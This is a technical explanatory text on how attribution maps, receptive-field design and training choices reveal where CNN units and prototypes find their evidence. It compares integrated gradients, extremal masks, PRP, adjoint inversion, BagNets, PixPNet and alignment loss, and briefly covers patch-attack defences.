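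*Integrated gradients* deals with the plateaus that a single gradient misses. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x. *BOLDreams* (2025) applies it to the activation F of a single unit, with an all-zero image as the baseline:

G_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The usual version also multiplies G_i by x_i − x′_i, so that the values for all pixels add up to the difference in activation between the two images. The unit y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the discussion of effective fields has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives 1, the amount by which the activation falls when the pixel is set to 0.

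The method is also useful for the boat unit that needs water, y = 10 · ReLU(b + w − 1). If b and w rise together from 0 to 1, the hull and the water each receive a total of 5. The map still looks like a picture of the hull, because the hull's total is spread over 1,000 pixels and the water's over 9,000. Adding up the values over each region reveals the water's contribution, which a reader who looks only at the brightest pixels will miss.

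### Searching for pixels that suffice

An optimised mask is a more direct test, because it shows the network an altered photograph. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the idea for class scores in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), mainly by looking for a small region whose removal lowers the score. A later technique, extremal perturbation, looks for the region that best preserves the target. For a unit's activation y, it searches for a mask m, with values between 0 and 1 and a fixed total area, that maximises

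y(m · x + (1 − m) · x̃)

where x̃ is a version of the photograph with little information, for example a strongly blurred copy. Gradient ascent adjusts the mask over many runs of the network.

For the boat unit, suppose that hidden pixels count as neither hull nor water. To keep half of the activation, b + w must be at least 1.5. The smallest mask that does this keeps all 1,000 hull pixels and 4,500 water pixels, so most of the visible area is water. A mask that keeps only 1,000 pixels gives an activation of 0 whichever pixels it keeps, so the result depends heavily on the chosen mask size.

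Searching for the smallest region whose removal eliminates the activation gives a different answer. Hiding just the hull lowers the activation from 10 to 0, so this region contains no water. The two searches also disagree when evidence is redundant. If either of two bedside lamps can activate the lamp unit, preserving the activation requires keeping only one lamp visible, while removing it requires hiding both. Both masks are valid, but a caption should state which search was used.

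Searching separately for a mask of each area can also produce smaller regions that don't lie inside the larger ones. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* trains a small network that takes the desired area as an input and produces the mask, so the masks change more continuously as the area grows.

### Tests against enlarged activation maps

Gautam and colleagues tested enlarged maps on a network that had learned a shortcut. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training photographs and trained a ProtoPNet to sort traffic signs into five categories. The network recognised 100% of the stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it.

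In the enlarged similarity maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes appeared to have learned part of the square. Removing these two lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, which was consistent with the maps. Gautam and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, and accuracy on these signs rose to 88.8%, while accuracy on signs without the square stayed at 38.2%. The square was still raising accuracy by about 50 percentage points, so the remaining prototypes must have been responding to it too.

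In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the enlarged maps often highlighted areas next to the square. The PRP maps highlighted the square itself for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than others. Gautam and colleagues judged this by eye. The retraining experiment shows that the enlarged maps missed something but doesn't measure how accurate PRP is.

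The blackout test by Xu-Darme and colleagues does measure this, since the relevance-based map that outperformed enlargement there was PRP. SmoothGrads, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph, also marked the important pixels better than enlargement did. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) also reports that, when PRP was used to locate the evidence, ProtoPNet relied on the background considerably more often when built on VGG-19 than on ResNet-50. So a more faithful map can still show that a network uses the background.

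Adjoint inversion, the method in Shu's preprint, produces an image for each unit by sending the unit's activations back through the unchanged network. Between stages, it subtracts the signal's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Shu trains these scales and offsets so that a weighted sum of all units' images reproduces the photograph. To explain a class, the method sums the images using the classifier's weights for that class, some of which are negative.

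Shu compared these class maps with three methods that enlarge combinations of activation maps. One of them is Grad-CAM, and another is Score-CAM, which weights each unit's map by how well the pixels it highlights support the class. The network was a ConvNeXt-Base. For the *deletion score*, one removes pixels in order of importance and records the class probability as it falls. The score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. These are the results for bird photographs from CUB:

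| Measure | Score-CAM | Adjoint inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.426 | 0.164 |
| Mean IoU with the bird | 0.576 | 0.319 |
| Photographs whose highest value lies on the bird | 54.4% | 88.8% |

The best deletion score among the three older methods was 0.409. On photographs of cats and dogs, adjoint inversion scored 0.384, compared with 0.571 for the best of the others. Score-CAM again had the highest IoU, 0.470 compared with 0.428.

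### Why removal and overlap rank methods differently

Suppose a bird fills half of a photograph, and the network recognises it only by its head, which is a tenth of the bird. The class probability starts at 1 and falls in proportion to how much of the head is deleted. If a map marks only the head, the probability reaches 0 once 5% of the image's pixels are deleted. The map's deletion score is therefore 0.025, but its IoU with the bird is just 0.10. A map that marks the whole bird evenly has a perfect IoU, but its deletion score is 0.25, ten times worse, because it doesn't rank the head above the rest of the bird.

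A map can also get a higher overlap score simply because it is large. Shu reports that the animals fill about 40–55% of the area in these photographs, so a map that highlighted every pixel would have an IoU of roughly 0.40 to 0.55. That is well above adjoint inversion's 0.319 on birds and not far below Score-CAM's 0.576. A random pixel would lie on the animal about half the time, so Score-CAM's 54.4% is a weak result.

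The deletion score is the more relevant measure for locating evidence, but like all covering tests, it creates artificial edges, which Zhang and Günther also warn about. Removing many scattered pixels creates more edges than removing one compact area, so a finely detailed map could lower the class probability partly by damaging the photograph. This probably doesn't explain all of adjoint inversion's advantage, because the method also led in the reverse test, which adds pixels in order of importance. On birds, it scored 0.762 in that test, against 0.628 for the best older method (higher is better).

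### Does a good class map mean a good unit map?

The scores for adjoint inversion apply to class maps, which combine all units. Its images for single units are much less selective. In Shu's examples, each image still shows the whole scene, including the background, and the images differ between units mainly in texture, colour and emphasis. A single pattern shared by all units accounts for 77.4% of their energy for ConvNeXt-Base on birds and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on pets. The background largely cancels out only when the classifier combines the units using its positive and negative weights.

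Training favors corrections that reproduce the photograph, which may put some of the scene into each unit's image, so spread-out images are not enough to conclude that every unit depends on the whole scene. In Shu's controls, untrained corrections produced images for birds that were about as spread out as the trained ones but hardly resembled the photograph. Their structural similarity to it was 0.014, compared with 0.378 after training, on a scale where 1 means identical. A weak penalty on spread-out images made them more concentrated and raised the similarity to 0.472. How widely a unit's evidence seems to extend therefore depends partly on the training objective.

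Shu also tested whether differences between units matter. Using one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu scored each unit by how much of its image's energy lay on the tail. Removing the 70% of units with the highest scores lowered the average probability of "Birman" in the test photographs to 0.61, compared with 0.83 when removing units at random and 0.88 when removing those with the lowest scores first. The tail-focused units clearly matter to the classifier, but the experiment removed units rather than pixels, so it doesn't show that the tail activated them.

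Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested attribution maps for targets inside a network directly in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, though they used transformers, which are attention-based networks, rather than CNNs. Their usual target was a concept vector, a direction in the space of activations at one position that stands for something like "car". These vectors are noisy. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the positions labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated positions. Attribution maps were more faithful and matched people's annotations better when the target came from the most active positions in the same image instead of the concept vector. If this carries over to CNNs, a map for the lamp unit should start from the unit's strongest cells in the photograph being explained.

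Achtibat and colleagues tested whether maps for individual units help people judge what influenced a prediction. They trained one classifier to use a black border around photographs and another to ignore it, then asked 25 people per explanation method whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP maps and example images, people answered correctly in 89.1% of the cases where the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% of those where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, no better than guessing, yet this group was the most confident. The CRP group saw example images as well as maps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the maps.

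*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses statistical tests to select groups of units in a network that processes DNA sequences, then applies CRP to show which DNA patterns these units detect. It calls the resulting maps descriptive and does not claim error control for them.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A map can look convincing without reflecting what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed similar and still showed the object's edges. If a network that has learned nothing about lamps produces a similar map, the map can't be evidence that a unit detects lamps.

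Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found a related problem in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). When a rule passes on only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the signal by non-negative numbers. After many layers, different starting signals converge towards the same pattern, so the map hardly depends on the layers near the target. PRP uses a rule of this kind in its convolutional layers. It did well in the blackout test, which suggests that it still finds important pixels, but the test doesn't rule out overly similar maps for different prototypes.

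Binder and colleagues criticised the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). They argued that randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged, so even a sound map should keep some of its structure. They also noted that uninformative, noisy maps can do well in the test. A large change is therefore weak evidence that a map is sound, though a map that barely changes is still suspect.

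If an attribution map starts from a hidden unit's own activation, the test has to randomise the layers between the unit and the pixels. The layers above the unit play no part in the map, so randomising them changes nothing. Shu's controls with untrained corrections don't randomise the layers below the unit, since they leave the network's own weights intact.

Even methods that depend on the weights can disagree, because they define a contribution differently. The unit that outputs the larger of two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.8, makes this easy to see. With black as the baseline, the methods give these values:

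| Method | Brighter pixel | Dimmer pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Covering one pixel at a time | 0.1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the difference | 0.9 | 0 |
| LRP, with all relevance going to the maximum | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A pixel's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the unit's output over every order in which the pixels could be restored. Of these methods, only this one credits the dimmer pixel, which would keep the output almost as high if the brighter one were missing. Attributions also depend on the baseline: with a white baseline instead of a black one, integrated gradients gives the brighter pixel −0.1 instead of 0.9, because the unit's output is lower for the image than for the baseline.

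### Which map answers which question?

The photograph of the boat on the lake shows how the choice of tool affects what a reader would conclude:

| Tool | Question it answers | Highlighted area |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged activation map | Where is the unit active? | A patch around the centre of the boat |
| Gradient map, cut off at half its maximum | Which pixels would change the activation most if they changed slightly? | The hull |
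| Smallest mask that keeps half the activation | Which pixels suffice to produce that activation? | The hull and half of the water |

LRP and integrated gradients serve a further purpose, dividing the activation among the pixels, and their results depend on the rule or baseline. For naming the unit, the mask is the most informative of the three tools here, because it includes the water without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. It also takes the most computation, and its result holds only for the chosen area and method of hiding pixels.

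## Can a network be built so that its units stay local?

An attribution map estimates where a unit's evidence lies in a network that has already been trained. Researchers can also build a new network in which the evidence must lie near the active cell, or at least tends to. Some limit the theoretical receptive field so that a cell has no connection to distant pixels. Others keep wide receptive fields and train the network to rely less on pixels outside the segment.

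### BagNets: classifying from small patches

A 1 × 1 kernel covers a single position, so it does not widen the receptive field. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the 3 × 3 kernels in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 kernels. This reduced the receptive field of the last convolutional layer from 483 pixels to 33, 17 or 9, depending on the version. They called these networks BagNets, after older "bag-of-features" methods that count small image features and ignore their arrangement.

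A BagNet describes each patch by the values of 2,048 units, and a linear classifier turns these values into a score for every class. The network then averages the scores over all patches with equal weight, so one can read off exactly how much each patch contributed to the total. The average does not depend on how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge note that five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

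In the 17-pixel version, 99.4% of a 224-pixel photograph cannot affect a given cell. The cells' centres are 8 pixels apart, so bilinear interpolation turns a single active cell into a segment less than 16 pixels wide. The segment and the theoretical field are nearly the same region, so there is no need to measure whether the evidence lies close to the highlight.

Limiting a network to small patches makes surprising highlights easier to believe. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In an ordinary ResNet, a highlight on the fingers could reflect evidence from the fish next to them, but in a BagNet this is possible only if part of the fish is in the same small patch.

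Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, compared the three versions with ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes:

| Network | Field in pixels | Largest share of a 224-pixel photograph | Accuracy, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 100% | 99.6% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 0.6% | 95.9% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 0.2% | 92.5% |

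Keeping units local reduces accuracy much more when the classes are harder to tell apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, BagNet-17 reaches 56.5% and ResNet-50 76.1%. Brendel and Bethge report *top-5 accuracy*, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. BagNet-17 scores 80.5% on this measure, about as good as AlexNet, and BagNet-33 scores 87.6%. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their maps less.

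Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from lost context. BagNet-33 misclassified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like the edges of green apples. But VGG-16 also misclassified this photograph, so a wider receptive field doesn't always prevent such mistakes. The small field also limits what a unit can detect. BagNet-33 can have units for pieces of lampshade but not for a whole large lamp. It also can't have a unit that responds to a boat only when water surrounds it, unless the boat is tiny. Water could still count as evidence for "boat", but that evidence would come from the cells covering the water, and the map would show it there.

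### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

If an ordinary network also adds up evidence from small patches, its wide receptive fields matter less in practice. Brendel and Bethge tested this by replacing patches that together covered a quarter of the photograph with their average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the separate effects on a class score add up to the joint effect, provided the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, this was nearly true for patches more than 30 pixels apart, although its last layer has a receptive field of 212 pixels. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

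They also used BagNet maps to choose which pixels to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 patches (8 × 8 pixels each) that BagNet-17 ranked highest lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.263. The best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.379. The two networks therefore seem to rely on similar parts of a photograph. However, this test measures class scores, so a single ResNet unit could still depend on distant context.

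Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to check attribution methods, because the contribution of every patch in a BagNet is known. Ordinary networks have no known correct map to check against.

### PixPNet: boxes that match the field

Most earlier prototypical-part networks had a mean receptive field of 100% of the image. Carmichael and colleagues designed PixPNet to have smaller fields and to draw boxes that match them.

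Their algorithm starts by setting each pixel's field to the pixel itself. It then goes through the network's operations in order, finds which positions each new cell reads, and combines their fields. With two successive 3-wide kernels, for example, the first three cells of the first layer have the fields 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. The first cell of the second layer reads all three, so its field is 1–5. Where a shortcut joins the main path, the algorithm combines the fields from both. It keeps blocks separate if they can't be merged into one, so the result also records holes in the field.

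To show where a prototype matched, PixPNet draws the exact field of the cell with the highest similarity. For a heat map, it paints every cell's similarity over that cell's field and keeps the highest value wherever fields overlap:

M(p) = max { s_u · T_u(p) : pixel p lies in the field of cell u }

Here s_u is the similarity at cell u, and T_u is a bell-shaped weight that is highest at the centre of the field. Taking the maximum fits the network, which classifies by each prototype's highest similarity. It also avoids the bias towards the middle of the photograph that a sum would introduce.

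The σ of the weight T_u is set to the longer side of the theoretical field, not measured from the effective field, so T_u is still at 88% of its maximum at the middle of the field's edge. With the σ of 30 pixels estimated for AlexNet's pool5 layer, it would be below 1% of its maximum there. Carmichael and colleagues say the weighting hardly changes the heat maps. They use it mainly to rank pixels that would otherwise have equal values when they test the maps.

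To find suitable networks, they cut 21 pretrained networks at various layers, attached a simple classifier and trained each for 10 rounds on ImageNette. They looked for the best accuracy at each mean field size, then built PixPNets from some of these networks and trained them on uncropped photographs of 200 bird species. The field of a cell in the middle of the map follows from the formula for r:

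| Network and layer | Mean field | Field of a middle cell | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 9.8% | 72.9% |
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 11.5% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 19.9% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13, fifth pooling layer | 33.5% | 48.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 89.6% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 100% | 80.1% |
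| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 100% | 81.8% |

Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. The claim is reasonable for the first two rows, where the boxes are at most 70 and 76 pixels wide. But in the version based on the last pooling layer of VGG-16, a correct box in the middle of the photograph covers 90% of it, and in the most accurate version, a correct box covers the whole photograph.

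The table doesn't isolate the effect of field size, because the networks with wider fields also have more layers. Accuracy also depends on the architecture. A version based on an early stage of ResNet-18 has a mean field of 15.4%, almost the same as the VGG-16 version in the third row, but its accuracy is only 57.2%.

Small fields improved the maps. In the test that restores a photograph's pixels one by one, the VGG-13 version with a mean field of 9.7% needed 13.0% of the pixels to recover the prototype's original similarity, compared with 84.1% when using the enlarged similarity map. For the ResNet-18 version, the figures were 4.1% with exact fields, 96.8% with enlargement and 25.4% with PRP, the relevance-based method. So mapping similarities onto small, exact fields worked better here than tracing relevance through the network.

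A small field doesn't stop the box from moving, however. The field guarantees that pixels outside it cannot change a cell's similarity, but which cell has the highest similarity depends on the whole photograph. Carmichael and colleagues added noise to the photographs and checked whether each prototype still matched the same parts of the bird. It did so in 45.0% of cases for the VGG-13 version with small fields and 64.2% for the VGG-19 version. (They used windows of 72 × 72 pixels for all networks, so the difference doesn't come from the size of the boxes.)

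Djoumessi and colleagues later combined the two designs in Proto-BagNets, which use prototypical parts in a network with BagNet's small fields.

### Why patch defences rely on the theoretical field

Small receptive fields are also useful against *adversarial patches*. These are small areas of an image, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, whose pixels an attacker chooses so that a classifier fails. A defender wants to know how many cells such a patch can affect. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, the fields are r pixels wide and their centres are s pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch only if it starts at one of p + r − 1 positions, and a new field starts every s pixels. Along each side of the map, the patch can therefore reach at most

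w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel photograph is about 32 pixels wide. In BagNet-17, with s = 8, it reaches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 26 × 26 = 676 cells. In ResNet-50, the formula gives 17 cells per side, but the map has only 7, so the patch can reach all of them.

A small patch can disrupt ResNet-50 cells far from it, even though most of the influence on a cell comes from near its centre. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues tested patches covering 3% of the image on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using the most effective of five random positions for each. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9% of the patched photographs. The team also applied the network's classifier to each cell separately. The share of cells giving the correct class fell from 40.1% before the attack to 15.6% after it, so at least 61% of the correct cells had become wrong.

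A small effective field therefore doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do. It describes the average response to tiny changes in ordinary photographs, but an attacker makes large changes chosen for their effect.

If a network averages its cells, a few cells with huge values can determine the result, even when the theoretical field is small. For each class, PatchGuard therefore finds the window of w × w cells with the most evidence for it, ignores those cells and adds up the rest. For some photographs, Xiang and colleagues can then prove that no patch of the given size, in any position, can change the network's correct answer. With BagNet-17 and patches covering 2% of the photograph, the proof works for 26.0% of ImageNet photographs, and accuracy without an attack is 54.6%.

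The middle of the three field sizes did best. On ImageNette, with patches covering 3% of the photograph, the share of photographs with a proof was 79.8% for BagNet-9, 83.0% for BagNet-17 and 82.1% for BagNet-33. A wider field makes the network more accurate but lets a patch reach more cells.

### Training a network to ignore distant pixels

Sacha and colleagues keep the architecture and change the training. Their *alignment loss* penalises a prototype whose similarity map changes when the rest of the photograph disappears:

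1. Run the photograph x through the network and choose a random prototype of the correct class. Its similarity map is s.
2. Enlarge the map and keep only the pixels with the highest 10% of values. Set all other pixels of the photograph to zero.
3. Run the masked photograph through the network to get a new map, s̄, for the same prototype.
4. Add λ · ‖s − s̄‖₂ to the usual training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

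The extra run makes training about 40% longer. Sacha and colleagues combine the loss with *masking augmentation*, which adds almost no computation. In half of the training photographs, it adds noise to between one and six random rectangles or replaces them with grey or random pixels. Each side of a rectangle is 10–50% as long as the corresponding side of the photograph. The network has to recognise the bird from what remains visible.

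They tested the result with their own benchmark, which changes pixels outside the box to weaken the prototype's response. These are the results for the best version of each model, with ResNet-34 and bird photographs:

| Model | Best version | Activation change | Location change | Accuracy on original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Masking and loss, λ = 10 | 23.7% → 1.7% | 24.0% → 8.5% | 76.4% → 76.5% |
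| TesNet | Masking only | 3.4% → 0.1% | 16.0% → 9.0% | 81.6% → 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | Masking and loss, λ = 10 | 11.2% → 8.4% | 31.8% → 30.0% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | Masking and loss, λ = 1 | 6.5% → 1.7% | 27.7% → 20.7% | 82.5% → 82.9% |

ProtoPNet improved greatly, while ProtoPool hardly changed. None of these versions lost accuracy on the original photographs, and all kept more of their accuracy on the altered ones. ProtoPNet's accuracy on the altered photographs, for example, rose from 68.2% to 74.0%. But the best setting differs between models, and a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. With λ = 10 and masking, ProtoTree's accuracy on the original photographs fell to 72.4%.

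The extra run isn't always worthwhile. On birds, masking alone lowered ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. On cars, masking alone barely lowered the activation change, from 28.4% to 28.3%, but adding the loss with λ = 10 reduced it to 1.3%.

### A guarantee compared with a better test result

Sacha and colleagues define misalignment as the largest change in a similarity map that any modification outside the mask can cause. Their benchmark uses only one method to search for harmful modifications. It found an activation change of only 1.7%, but a different search or a new background could cause a larger one. The architecture doesn't rule this out, because the trained network keeps its wide theoretical receptive fields.

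With a small theoretical field, no search is needed. If the benchmark's box covered the full field of the best-matching cell, no change outside the box could lower that cell's similarity, whatever the photograph or attack. The prototype's highest similarity therefore couldn't fall either, although another cell could overtake the first and move the box.

A box is guaranteed to contain all the evidence only if it is as large as the unit's receptive field. PixPNet's smallest boxes still cover up to a tenth of the photograph, and they don't show which pixels inside matter. A 70-pixel box may contain a bird's head, part of its wing and a branch. BagNets allow much smaller boxes but lose more accuracy on difficult tasks. Alignment training keeps the small boxes and, when λ is well chosen, reduces accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't guarantee that the boxes contain all the evidence.

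Both approaches also produce a new network with new units. They can help someone who is still choosing a model, but they can't show whether the lamp unit in Zhou and colleagues' trained AlexNet responds to the lamp or to the table beneath it.
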